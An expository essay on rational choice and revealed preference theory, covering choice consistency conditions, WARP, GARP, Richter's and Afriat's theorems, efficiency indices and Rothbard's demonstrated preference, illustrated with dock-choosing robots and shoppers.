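The cyclic agent violates this because its final choice depends on which pair it compares first. If it compares x with y first, x wins and then loses to z. If it compares y with z first, y wins and then loses to x. If it compares x with z first, z wins and then loses to y. Anyone who could set the order of the comparisons could therefore send the robot to any of the three docks.

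Path independence is equivalent to alpha and Aizerman's condition together, a result that Brandt and Harrenstein attribute to Aizerman and Malishevski (1981). Suppose both conditions hold, and let U be the combined shortlist, C(S) ∪ C(T). By alpha, anything the agent invokes from S ∪ T is on the shortlist of whichever half it came from, so it is in U, and by alpha again the agent invokes it from U. Since U contains everything invoked from S ∪ T, Aizerman's condition implies that the agent invokes nothing else from U. The agent therefore makes the same final choice from U as from S ∪ T.

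Now suppose path independence holds. Alpha follows from dividing T into S and the rest, T \ S. Everything the agent invokes from T must be in C(S) or C(T \ S), so anything it invokes from T that lies in S is in C(S). For Aizerman's condition, suppose C(T) ⊆ S ⊆ T. Applying path independence to T and itself gives C(C(T)) = C(T). The union of S and C(T) is S, and the union of S and T is T. Path independence then makes both C(S) and C(T) equal to C(C(S) ∪ C(T)), so C(S) = C(T).

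### Agents with more than one ranking

The two-order agent ranks docks by distance (y ≻ x ≻ z) and by price (z ≻ x ≻ y), and from any menu it chooses the top dock in each ranking. Its choices are path independent, although no single ranking rationalises them.

Every agent that satisfies alpha and Aizerman's condition on a finite set of options is like this, with some number of rankings. Lahiri, in *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting*, proves the theorem by induction and credits it to Aizerman and Malishevski. One can also build each ranking directly. From the full set of options, one removes an option that the agent invokes and writes it at the top of a list. One then repeats this with the remaining options, adding each removed option to the bottom of the list, until none remain.

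For any list made in this way, the highest-listed option on any menu M is one the agent invokes from M. When that option was removed, everything else on M was still available, so the agent invoked it from a set containing all of M. By alpha, the agent also invokes it from M.

Aizerman's condition ensures that whenever the agent invokes x from M, one of these lists puts x before everything else on M. To build that list, we take options one at a time. If the agent invokes x from what is left, we take x. If it doesn't, it must invoke something outside M, because if everything it invoked were in M, it would invoke x as well by Aizerman's condition. We then take one of the invoked options outside M and repeat. If the options outside M all run out, only M is left, and the agent invokes x from M, so we always take x before any other member of M. For the two-order agent, the procedure can produce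 the lists y, x, z and z, x, y, which are its two rankings.

De Bock and De Cooman give a reading of rejection that makes sense of such agents. On this reading, an agent that rejects an option from a menu holds that at least one option there is better, without necessarily knowing which. When the two-order agent rejects x from {x, y, z}, it is committed to "y or z is better than x" but not to "y is better than x", because x is better than y on price. Their theory applies to options that an agent can add together and scale, such as bets, and uses sets of strict partial orders to represent choices that meet its axioms. A definition of preference that compares two options at a time can't express "y or z is better than x". Under the every-menu reading, this agent therefore has no preferences, although its behaviour is systematic and easy to predict.

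### Beta and WARP: from a partial order to a weak order

The tie agent satisfies alpha, gamma and Aizerman's condition. On the every-menu reading its only ranking is x ≻ z, and it invokes exactly the docks that this ranking leaves maximal. It fails beta, which concerns options that the agent treats alike:

If x, y ∈ C(S) and S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(T) if and only if y ∈ C(T).

Beta requires that if the agent will take either of two options from a menu, and will still take one of them when the menu is enlarged, it will still take the other too. The tie agent violates beta. It will go to either y or z when only those are free, but when x is free as well, it will still go to y but not to z.

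If x is tea with a biscuit, y is coffee and z is plain tea, the table records the small-improvement test, and a customer with a preferential gap between tea and coffee may make these choices. They would be strange if the customer counted y and z as equally good, since x is better than z and should then be better than y as well. The table doesn't show whether the choices come from a gap or a bad measuring device.

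Border holds that any sensible strict preference must be asymmetric and transitive, but treats transitive indifference as only an ideal. The tie agent's strict preference is both asymmetric and transitive, but small failures of beta can combine to produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent finds the red ball in box 1 more attractive than the one in box 2, and the red ball in box 3 no better or worse than either. Considering red balls alone, the agent is a tie agent. The same holds for green balls, where box 2 beats box 3, and for blue balls, where box 3 beats box 1. Each pair of boxes has only one noticeable difference, which decides the agent's preference between them, so the agent prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1. No single colour produces this cycle,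 but an agent that chose between boxes in this way would fail alpha.

The weak axiom of revealed preference, WARP, rules out both kinds of agent:

If x ∈ C(S), y ∈ S, y ∈ C(T) and x ∈ T, then x ∈ C(T).

Under this axiom, if the agent invokes x when y is available, then whenever it invokes y with x available, it invokes x too. Brandt and Harrenstein give an equivalent form: when a menu shrinks and at least one option the agent invoked remains, the agent now invokes exactly the remaining options that it invoked before. The tie agent violates the axiom because, when its menu shrinks from {x, y, z} to {y, z}, it invokes both y and z, although y is the only remaining dock that it invoked before.

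All three readings of "ranked above" coincide exactly when WARP holds. The every-menu reading is the strongest and the some-menu reading the weakest, so all three coincide if and only if the some-menu reading implies the every-menu reading. This implication means that if the agent ever invokes y and passes over x, it never invokes x when y is available, which is what WARP requires. For the tie agent, the some-menu reading gives y ≻ z as well as x ≻ z, because the robot goes to y and passes over z when all three docks are free. The other two readings don't give y ≻ z, because the robot will go to z when only y and z are free.

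WARP is equivalent to alpha and beta together, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Sen. Suppose alpha and beta hold, the agent invokes x when y is available, and it invokes y from a menu T that contains x. By alpha it invokes both from {x, y}, so by beta it also invokes x from T, as WARP requires. Conversely, suppose WARP holds. For alpha, let the agent invoke x from T, let S be a subset of T that contains x, and let y be anything it invokes from S. The agent invoked x from T when y was available, so by WARP it also invokes x from S. For beta, if the agent invokes both x and y from S, and invokes y from a larger menu T that includes all of S, then by WARP it also invokes x from T.

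Brandt and Harrenstein credit the economist Kenneth Arrow (1959) with the theorem that WARP holds exactly when a complete and transitive ranking rationalises the choices. To construct the ranking, let x ≽ y mean that the agent invokes x from {x, y}, possibly along with y. This relation is complete because the agent always invokes something. To show that it is transitive, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z. If the agent invokes z from {x, y, z}, then by WARP it also invokes y, because it invokes y from {y, z}. If it invokes y, then by WARP it also invokes x, because it invokes x from {x, y}. It therefore invokes x in every case, and by alpha it also invokes x from {x, z}, so x ≽ z.

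The choices therefore come from a weak order. Because this ranking is complete, every maximal element is also a best element, so the agent invokes exactly the best options on each menu. If there are finitely many options in total, we can represent the ranking by a utility function, for instance by assigning each option the number of options ranked below it. Conversely, an agent that always invokes every option with the highest number on the menu satisfies WARP.

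An agent can satisfy every condition in this section without choosing sensibly. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who ranks $2 above $1,001 and $1,001 above $1. This person satisfies the conditions by taking $1,001 from {$1, $1,001} and $2 from {$1, $2, $1,001}. Whether violating a condition makes an agent irrational depends on how we describe the options.

### Two jobs that WARP does at once

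Schenone points out that WARP has two separate consequences for the pairwise ranking: that it corresponds to a weak order, and that it rationalises the agent's choices. He gives an axiom for each. Axiom τ guarantees the weak order. It requires that if the agent invokes only x from {x, z}, and invokes z from {y, z}, perhaps along with y, then it invokes only x from {x, y}. Axiom ρ guarantees that the ranking rationalises the choices:

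x ∈ C({x, y}) and x ∈ C(B ∪ {x}) if and only if x ∈ C(B ∪ {x, y}).

ρ lets an observer predict whether the agent will still invoke x after y is added to a menu, using only the agent's choice between x and y. Since ρ holds exactly when the pairwise ranking rationalises the choices, it is equivalent to alpha and gamma together. The tie agent satisfies ρ but not τ. The two-order agent satisfies τ, because the pairwise ranking ties all its docks, but it fails ρ, because that ranking doesn't explain why it avoids x when all three docks are free.

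| Condition | Orderly agent | Cyclic agent | Tie agent | Two-order agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Beta | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Gamma | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Aizerman | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Path independence | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| WARP | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Axiom τ | holds | fails | fails | holds |
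| Axiom ρ | holds | fails | holds | fails |

The cyclic agent satisfies beta only because it never invokes two docks from the same menu, so the condition never applies. Similarly, it satisfies gamma because no dock wins both of its pairs.

Testing these conditions requires knowing all of C(M), but an observer usually sees only one choice at a time. Suppose someone watches the tie agent on three evenings. With x and y free it happens to go to y, with y and z free it happens to go to z, and with x and z free it goes to x. An observer who took each choice to be the whole of C(M) would conclude that the agent's preferences are cyclic, although its ranking is a strict partial order. Border suggests asking the chooser to eliminate the options they wouldn't choose and treating the rest as C(M). He adds that this works in a laboratory but not for shoppers' purchases or voters' ballots.

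### Infinite menus

The menu of all whole numbers has no maximal element for an agent that prefers larger numbers, and a menu with an upper limit can also lack one. Suppose an agent can have any quantity strictly between 0 and 1 and always prefers more. For any quantity a on the menu, the number halfway between a and 1 is also on the menu and is larger.

If such an agent has to invoke something from this menu, it must either violate alpha or sometimes fail to take the larger of two quantities. Suppose it invokes a, and let b be a larger quantity on the menu. By alpha it would also invoke a from {a, b}, but an agent for whom more is better invokes only b from that pair.

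Two further conditions together guarantee a maximal element for any acyclic ranking. The first is that the menu is compact. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its limit points, like the set of quantities from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. In general, a menu is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it has finitely many members that also cover it. A set of options is open if, for each option in it, it also contains every option on the menu close enough to that one. The second condition is a form of continuity: if y ≻ x, then y also ranks above every option close enough to x.

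To see why these conditions are enough, let L(y) be the set of menu options that rank below y. Each L(y) is open by continuity. Suppose the menu had no maximal element. Then every option would rank below some other option, so the sets L(y) would cover the menu. By compactness, finitely many of them, L(y₁), ..., L(yₙ), would cover it. The finite set {y₁, ..., yₙ} has a maximal element because the ranking is acyclic. But that element is on the menu, so it lies in some L(yᵢ), which means yᵢ ranks above it. This contradicts its being maximal in the finite set, so the menu has a maximal element.

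When 0 and 1 are left out, compactness fails. The sets L(y) cover the menu, but any finite number of them reach only as far as the largest y. Continuity can fail even when the menu is compact. Suppose someone can fill a cup to any level from empty to full and prefers more coffee, except that a completely full cup spills, which is the worst result. Half a cup ranks above a full one but below every cup that is nearly full, so continuity fails and no level is maximal. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A person who most likes the cup exactly half full has a best level even if the menu leaves out its endpoints.

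The continuity condition works in only one direction, since it allows a small change in the better option to reverse the preference. This matters for an example in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023), which studies agents that learn from comparisons between outcomes. The example's agent has finitely many actions at each of finitely many steps. A policy gives the probability of each action after each possible history. The menu of policies is infinite because these probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1, but it is also compact.

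In the example, some outcomes count as an unacceptable risk. The agent ranks policies that have no chance of producing them by expected score, and places all other policies below these, ranked by how small the chance is. Adding even a slight risk to an excellent policy therefore drops it below a mediocre safe one. A small enough change to a policy can cause a sudden drop in rank but not a sudden rise, so a policy that ranks above another also ranks above everything close enough to the lower one. The continuity condition therefore holds, and a best policy exists. No reward function could produce this ranking for an agent that maximises expected total reward, because some sufficiently small risk would then be worth taking for a better score. Colaço Carr and colleagues use the example to show that an agent can have an optimal policy even when no reward function expresses its goal.

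## A shopper's purchases: preferences from an incomplete record

Checking conditions such as alpha and WARP requires knowing what the agent chooses from every menu. The owner of a warehouse could record those choices for three docks by moving crates around, but nobody could record them all for a shopper, because every combination of prices and spending gives her a different menu. A record of her purchases covers only a few of these menus and shows just one purchase from each. Economists therefore ask only whether any ordering fits the choices on record.

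### How prices and a purchase define a menu

A bundle lists the quantity of each good, so (1, 2) might be one packet of tea and two of coffee. A shopper's menu contains every bundle she can afford. A shop's records usually show the prices and what she bought, but not how much she had to spend. The usual remedy, which Caradonna and Chambers (2025) describe in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, is to assume that she spent all of it. If she buys x at prices p, she has spent p · x, the sum of price times quantity over all the goods, and her menu is:

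M = {y : p · y ≤ p · x}.

If she in fact kept some money back, her real menu was larger, and she passed over more than the record suggests.

Suppose a shopper makes these two purchases:

| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 1 tea, 2 coffee | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 2 tea, 1 coffee | 5 | 4 |

On each day she bought more of whichever drink was dearer, and she could have had the other day's bundle for less money.

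These purchases don't yet rule out an ordering, though they look inconsistent. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a shopper who counts all bundles as equally good could buy anything, so every record fits that ordering. A test needs a further assumption, and the natural one is that she prefers more to less. On Monday she could have bought three teas and one coffee for 5, which is Tuesday's bundle with an extra tea. She therefore ranks Monday's bundle at least as high as this larger one, which she ranks above Tuesday's. On Tuesday she could have bought one tea and three coffees for 5, which is Monday's bundle with an extra coffee, so by the same reasoning she ranks Tuesday's bundle above Monday's. Unless her tastes changed overnight, no ordering that prefers more to less fits both purchases.

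For purchases, let x R y mean that she bought x when she could have afforded y, and x P y that she bought x when y cost strictly less. If she prefers more to less, x R y shows that she ranks x at least as high as y, and x P y shows that she ranks x strictly higher. Under the weak axiom, x R y and y P x cannot both hold. The shopper violates it because she bought each of her bundles when the other cost strictly less.

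The argument requires that she could have used the money she could have saved. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example where a shopper couldn't. She buys one packet of tea when tea costs 3 and coffee 2, and one packet of coffee when the prices are the other way round. This fails the weak axiom too. But if packets are sold only whole and she just wants as many as possible, neither purchase is a mistake, because 3 buys only one packet of either drink. This doesn't apply to the shopper in the table, because the 1 she could have saved would buy a whole packet of the cheaper drink.

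### Why comparing purchases in pairs isn't enough

In 1938 Samuelson aimed to derive everything that utility theory implied about demand from restrictions on observable choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) explains that the weak axiom recovered most of it but left out a symmetry between goods. If a shopper receives just enough money to compensate her for each price change, a small rise in the price of tea should change her demand for coffee by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes her demand for tea. Samuelson wrote at the time that he could not see that this was "really an important problem". In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger axiom, which applies to chains of purchases as well as pairs, recovers the symmetry too.

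Chains matter because a record can leave out the menus on which an inconsistency would show up between two purchases. Suppose another shopper buys tea, coffee and biscuits, and spends 4 each month:

| Month | Prices of tea, coffee, biscuits | She buys | Cost of tea and biscuits | Cost of tea and coffee | Cost of coffee and biscuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1, 2, 3 | tea and biscuits | 4 | 3 | 5 |
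| February | 3, 1, 2 | tea and coffee | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| March | 2, 3, 1 | coffee and biscuits | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Any two of these bundles appear together on only one of her menus, so no two purchases can conflict and the weak axiom holds. But she ranks tea and biscuits above tea and coffee, tea and coffee above coffee and biscuits, and coffee and biscuits above tea and biscuits. She is like the cyclic robot in a warehouse where crates always block at least one dock.

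If every good had cost 2 in April and she had again spent 4, all three bundles would have been on her menu. Whichever she bought, she would have violated the weak axiom, because in an earlier month she had bought one of the others even though it cost more than the bundle she chose in April. This is how the weak axiom rules out cycles when the choices from every menu of up to three options are known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen showed that the weak and strong axioms are equivalent in that case. Shopping records rarely include the menus this equivalence requires.

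Houthakker's strong axiom forbids any cycle of purchases in which the shopper could each time have afforded the next bundle, and the bundles differ. It suits a shopper who has exactly one best bundle on every budget, but it is too strict for one with ties. Suppose tea and coffee both cost 1, and someone buys (1, 2) one day and (2, 1) the next. She may simply not mind which she has, yet the strong axiom counts this as a violation. In 1982 Hal Varian stated a version that allows ties, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It forbids only cycles that contain a strict comparison:

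There is no chain x₁ R x₂ R ... R xₙ with xₙ P x₁.

The weak axiom itself comes in two forms, which makes the literature confusing. In Samuelson's form, any two different bundles that were each affordable when she bought the other count as a violation. This is what the earlier statement of WARP amounts to if each purchase is the whole of C(M). *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) uses this form and notes that the strong axiom then implies both the weak axiom and GARP, while neither of those implies the other. Dziewulski and colleagues require one of the two comparisons to be strict, which makes the weak axiom a special case of GARP. The three shoppers so far show the differences:

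| Axiom | Monday and Tuesday shopper | Shopper with equal prices | Three-month shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak axiom, Samuelson's form | fails | fails | holds |
| Weak axiom, one comparison strict | fails | holds | holds |
| Strong axiom | fails | fails | fails |
| GARP | fails | holds | fails |

The example of the three-month shopper needs three goods because, with only two, the strict form of the weak axiom already implies GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues trace this result to a 1958 paper by Rose. With more goods, a shopper's choices can satisfy the axiom and still reveal a cycle of preferences. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), she could then be maximising a preference that ranks every pair of bundles but isn't transitive.

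### Richter's congruence condition

In 1966 Richter answered the question for options of any kind and any collection of menus, provided the record gives all of C(M) for each menu it covers. In his setting, x R y means that the agent invokes x from some recorded menu that contains y, and x P y means that it also passes over y there. P is therefore the some-menu reading of "ranked above". His congruence condition again forbids a chain x₁ R x₂ R ... R xₙ with xₙ P x₁. So if a chain leads from x to y, and the agent invokes y from a recorded menu that contains x, then it must invoke x from that menu too. WARP requires this only for chains with a single link.

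Congruence is necessary because, if it failed, an ordering that fits the choices would have to rank x₁ both at least as high as xₙ and below it. To show that it is sufficient, one constructs an ordering from the record in two steps.

The first step is to extend R to a relation R*, where x R* y means that x is y or that a chain of R comparisons leads from x to y. R* is transitive, but it may leave many pairs unranked. The second step is to rank those pairs one at a time. If no chain leads from x to y or from y to x, one can put x above y without causing a cycle, since a cycle would need a chain from y back to x. One then adds the comparisons implied by the new chains and moves on to the next unranked pair. With finitely many options, this extends R* to a complete and transitive order. The mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that such an extension also exists for infinitely many options,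 and Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, list his paper among the earliest on completing a partial ranking.

We still need to check that the completed order fits the record. If the agent chooses x from a menu M, then x R y for every other y in M, so x is a best element of M. If the agent passes over some y in M and chooses x, then x P y, and by congruence no chain leads from y to x. So x was strictly above y before the second step, and it stays there because reversing or tying the pair would have needed a cycle. Hence y isn't a best element, and the agent chooses exactly the best elements of every recorded menu.

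Most of the resulting order may have nothing to do with the agent. In the second step the modeller could have put y above x instead, and the order would have fitted the agent's choices equally well. The fitting orders all agree on exactly the comparisons in R*, which follows from a 1941 theorem by Dushnik and Miller that Caradonna and Chambers extend. Even R* can include comparisons the agent never made. For the robot that works in two buildings, every fitting order ranks x above w, although the robot never chooses between them.

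An incomplete record therefore makes it easier to find an ordering that fits. The cyclic robot's full table violates congruence, but if we delete the menu {x, z} from its record, the remaining choices fit the ordering x, y, z.

### Afriat's theorem

Richter's condition doesn't apply directly to a shop's records, because they give one bundle from each menu and not the whole of C(M). For purchases, the strict comparisons have to come from prices and the assumption that more is better. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed what a finite record of this kind can establish. Number the purchases, and let xᵢ be the bundle that the shopper bought at prices pᵢ. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the following statements are equivalent:

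- Some complete and transitive preference fits the record, and for every bundle there is a better one as close to it as you like.
- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for all i and j, uᵢ ≤ uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ · (xᵢ − xⱼ).
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the record.

Here, preferences fit the record if they rank each purchase at least as high as everything else on its menu. The first statement replaces "more is better" with local non-satiation, a weaker assumption that still ensures the shopper wouldn't waste money.

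*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits Varian with an economic reading of the inequalities in the third statement, in which uᵢ is the utility of purchase i and λᵢ is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought at the time. Each inequality then means that another bundle's utility can exceed that of purchase j by no more than the bundle's extra cost at the prices on the day of purchase j, converted into utility at the rate λⱼ.

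For the Monday and Tuesday shopper, each bundle cost 1 less than the one she bought on the other day. The inequalities become:

u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − λ(Tuesday)

u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − λ(Monday)

Since both λs are positive, each purchase would have to have less utility than the other, so no such numbers exist.

Now suppose a more sensible shopper makes the purchases the other way round, buying two teas and one coffee on Monday, when coffee is dear, and one tea and two coffees on Tuesday. Each purchase costs 4, and the other day's bundle would have cost 5. The inequalities hold if both utilities are 4 and both λs are 1. Afriat's construction turns these numbers into a utility function for all bundles by taking the lowest of the ceilings:

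U(y) = the minimum over i of uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ · (y − xᵢ).

For a tea packets and b coffee packets, this works out as U = min(a + 2b, 2a + b).

The constructed U always ranks a purchase at least as high as anything else on its menu. If y was on the menu for purchase i, then pᵢ · (y − xᵢ) is zero or negative, so U(y) is at most uᵢ. For xᵢ itself, the ceiling from purchase i is exactly uᵢ, and the inequalities ensure that no other ceiling is lower. So U(xᵢ) = uᵢ, which is at least U(y).

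The theorem reduces a search through infinitely many utility functions to a finite calculation. A record of 100 purchases gives 9,900 inequalities in 200 unknowns. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so linear programming can find a solution or show that none exists. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) credits this method to Diewert in 1973 and the equivalence with GARP to Varian. One can also check GARP directly by making a table of which pairs of purchases stand in the relation R, adding the pairs linked by chains, and looking for a strict comparison that leads back to the start. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of purchases, because this method doesn't examine each possible cycle separately.

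Afriat's utility function is one of many that fit the sensible shopper's purchases. Multiplying the number of teas by the number of coffees also works, since (2, 1) has the highest product on Monday's menu and (1, 2) has the highest on Tuesday's. Afriat's function ranks four teas and no coffee equal to her Monday purchase, while the product ranks them lower, and we can't tell from her purchases which is right.

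### How badly a record fails

Real shoppers often fail GARP, and the test alone doesn't show whether their choices are slightly or wildly inconsistent. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of this, now called Afriat's efficiency index or the critical cost-efficiency index. It uses a number e between 0 and 1, and a bundle counts as one the shopper passed over only if it cost at most the fraction e of what she spent. With e = 1 this is the ordinary test. Lowering e discards comparisons with bundles that cost nearly as much as her purchase, so cycles begin to disappear. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no violation of GARP remains.

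The Monday and Tuesday shopper spent 5 each day, when the other day's bundle would have cost 4. Each comparison counts if 4 ≤ 5e, which means e must be at least 0.8. Above 0.8, each bundle is strictly preferred to the other, which violates GARP. At exactly 0.8, neither comparison is strict, so GARP holds and her index is 0.8.

This means that some strictly increasing utility function gives each purchase at least as much utility as every bundle that cost 80% as much or less. The sensible shopper's function, min(a + 2b, 2a + b), is one. It gives Monday's purchase of one tea and two coffees a utility of 4. She paid 5 for that purchase, but two teas and one coffee would have given her the same utility for 4, so she wasted a fifth of her money. Dziewulski and colleagues mention another interpretation, in which the shopper can't distinguish bundles that are too similar, much as the tie agent couldn't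 distinguish similar distances.

The index can make a failure look smaller than it is, because removing one comparison is enough to break a cycle. If the alternative had cost 95% of her spending on one day and 60% on the other, the index would be 0.95. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can even be 1 when GARP fails. Suppose both drinks cost 1 on Monday and Tuesday's prices are as before. Monday's purchase then costs exactly as much as the alternative, so any e below 1 removes that comparison and breaks the cycle. This extreme case requires an exact tie in cost, which is unlikely if prices and quantities vary continuously.

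A pass can also be misleading, because the record may have had little chance of failing. A shopper who split 5 between tea and coffee at random on Monday and again on Tuesday would violate GARP only if each purchase fell in a particular third of its budget line. This happens one time in nine, so the shopper would pass eight times in nine. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that the test gets weaker as the number of goods grows. In their example with two budgets, about 82% of possible behaviour passes with two goods and about 95% with three. For a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added, as long as relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying across goods.

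A shopper violates GARP only if her choices form a cycle, and every such cycle includes at least one bundle that she could also have afforded on a trip when prices were higher on average, relative to her budget, than when she bought it. That is possible only if she concentrated her spending on goods that were relatively cheap at the higher prices. With hundreds of goods, hardly any ways of dividing a budget are that lopsided. A supermarket customer who passes GARP on a handful of trips has therefore given us little evidence that she is maximising anything.

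### Further assumptions and hidden cycles

Economists usually want to assume more about preferences than that they form an ordering. Sometimes the extra assumption rules out no further records. Afriat's function is always concave, so, as *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) notes, assuming a concave utility function has no testable consequences beyond those of local non-satiation. But this depends on the menus. Quah and Tang note that with nonlinear prices, a record can fit some ordering without fitting a convex one, on which a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. Their results imply that this can't happen with bulk discounts, as long as each further unit of a good costs no more than the one before. It can happen when unit prices rise with the quantity bought. Suppose a shopper once bought y and once bought z, each time when she could have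 afforded x. On a convex ordering that fits these purchases, a half-and-half mixture of y and z is at least as good as x. But if large quantities carried a surcharge on the day she bought x, then y and z may both have been too expensive while the mixture cost less than x. If she prefers more to less, her purchase that day puts x above the mixture, so no convex ordering fits all three purchases.

Other assumptions can fail on a single purchase. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example that amounts to a bet on a fair coin. A ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 2, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails costs 1. The shopper buys one heads ticket. GARP holds because there is no second purchase to conflict with the first. But for the same money she could have bought two tails tickets, which would have given her the same chance of winning twice as much. Her choice therefore doesn't fit any preference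 ordering that ranks a larger prize above a smaller one when the chances are equal.

Caradonna and Chambers study assumptions that link one comparison to many others. Their example concerns two prizes, a pair of socks (a) and a bottle of wine (b), with delivery some number of days from now. The pair (a, 2) means socks in two days. An observer sees three strict preferences:

- (b, 0) ≻ (a, 0): wine today over socks today.
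- (a, 1) ≻ (b, 2): socks tomorrow over wine in two days.
- (a, 2) ≻ (b, 1): socks in two days over wine tomorrow.

All six options are different, so the comparisons don't even form a chain, let alone a cycle, and by Richter's theorem some ordering fits them. Now assume that the preference is stationary, meaning that delaying both prizes by the same number of days never changes their ranking. Preferring wine to socks today then implies preferring wine to socks tomorrow and in two days as well. These implied rankings join the observed ones in a cycle:

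(b, 1) ≻ (a, 1) ≻ (b, 2) ≻ (a, 2) ≻ (b, 1).

The person may be reasonable. If they have a guest tonight and otherwise don't drink, they could rank wine today first, socks on any day next, and wine on any later day last. This ordering fits all three observations, so the cycle shows only that the ordering isn't stationary. Passing the ordinary test is therefore no evidence for a model's extra assumptions. Each assumption needs its own consistency test or a proof that the ordinary test already covers it. Afriat's theorem provides such a proof for concavity.

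For stationary preferences over dated prizes, the test is a small extension of Richter's. It adds to the record every comparison obtained by delaying both options in an observed comparison by the same amount, then checks for cycles. Caradonna and Chambers prove that this method works for any assumption that a preference stays the same under a family of changes, provided the order of the changes doesn't matter. Delays qualify because waiting two days and then three is the same as waiting three and then two. If the only permitted change is to leave everything as it is, the result reduces to Richter's theorem.

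When the order does matter, the test can miss an inconsistency. The earlier version of the paper, Caradonna and Chambers (2024), has an example about someone who eats one fruit a day. Let x and y be two long sequences of daily fruit. Stationarity now means that putting the same fruit in front of both sequences doesn't change their ranking. The person makes four choices:

- An apple followed by x over a banana followed by y.
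- A banana followed by x over an apple followed by y.
- Cherries followed by y over a dragonfruit followed by x.
- A dragonfruit followed by y over cherries followed by x.

Suppose the shopper ranks y at least as high as x. Then banana-y (a banana followed by y) is at least as good as banana-x, and apple-y is at least as good as apple-x. This creates a cycle in which apple-x is better than banana-y, which is at least as good as banana-x, which is better than apple-y, which is at least as good as apple-x. Ranking x at least as high as y creates a similar cycle through the cherries and the dragonfruit. Yet adding fruit to the front of the observed options creates no cycle, because the observed choices include no ranking of x against y.

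Caradonna and Chambers handle such cases with a more general test, which they acknowledge may be hard to carry out in practice. It is based on methods for automated theorem proving and tracks sets of rankings that can't all hold. The contradiction also depends on completeness, which requires the person to rank x against y or count them as equally good. Someone with no ranking between the two sequences could make all four choices and still have stationary, transitive preferences.

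## A single observed act: what was done and what would have been done

All the definitions of "ranked above" compare an agent's choices across menus, but at any moment an agent faces one menu and does one thing. Even the shoppers' short records combined purchases from different days. One response is to accept that an act supports only a few comparisons, all of them about the agent's preferences at the moment it acts. Another is to define preference by what the agent would have chosen from other menus, including menus it never faces.

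### What one act puts on record

The economist Murray Rothbard draws a more cautious conclusion in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956). If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film, Rothbard infers only that the man ranked the concert higher at that time. Rothbard calls this "demonstrated preference".

Komendarczyk and colleagues define it formally. Their agents rank ends, meaning the goals that actions aim at. An agent demonstrates a preference for end E over a different end F at time t, written E ▷ F, if:

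- the agent performs an action at t that aims at E, and
- a different action, which aims at F, is available to the agent at t.

The running example is Robinson Crusoe. Building a net and building a boat share the end "capital", and each of his other actions has its own end.

| Day | Available actions | What Crusoe does | Preferences on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forage, build a net | builds a net | capital ▷ subsistence |
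| 2 | the same, plus fish from the shore and build a boat | builds a boat | capital ▷ subsistence, capital ▷ shore catch |
| 3 | the same, plus fish in deep water | fishes in deep water | deep catch ▷ subsistence, deep catch ▷ capital, deep catch ▷ shore catch |

On any one day, the same end is always on the left of ▷, since by axiom an agent performs at most one action at a time and each action has exactly one end. If E ▷ F, then E was the end of the act. For F ▷ G to hold at the same moment, F would have to be the end of that act too. So the day's record never contains a chain, transitivity holds vacuously, and the record is a strict partial order whatever Crusoe does.

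Even this short record depends on some interpretation. Komendarczyk and colleagues treat walking to work and walking for exercise as different actions because they have different purposes. An observer who sees a man walking has to know why before recording any preference.

The definition resembles the some-menu reading applied to a single menu but requires less. On the some-menu reading, x ranks above y only if the agent isn't disposed to choose y from that menu at all. Here it is enough that the agent didn't choose y this time.

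### Where the rest of the ordering comes from

Crusoe's act on day 2 doesn't show how he ranks subsistence against a shore catch. In the formal system he nevertheless has a complete ranking of the ends on his menu, because the authors assume one. They require ≻ to be transitive and asymmetric, and add three further axioms:

- Grounding: if E ▷ F, then E ≻ F.
- Always acting: at every moment the agent performs some action.
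- Comparability: for any two different ends on the menu, one ranks above the other.

The axioms of grounding and always acting rank the end of the performed action first. The other axioms rank the ends below it, but the act provides no evidence for that ranking. With n ends on the menu, one act settles n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs and leaves (n − 1)! possible orders for the remaining ends. With ten ends, one act settles nine of the 45 pairs, and 362,880 orderings fit it equally well.

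This is why the authors write that the order "outruns its record". They also concede that no finite history of choices could certify the comparability axiom. The gap between the order and the record affects what they can infer about costs. They define an agent's opportunity cost as the highest-ranked end it gave up, which is the second-ranked end on the menu. On day 2 this could be either subsistence or the shore catch. The authors construct two versions of Crusoe who face the same menus and act identically throughout but have different opportunity costs that day.

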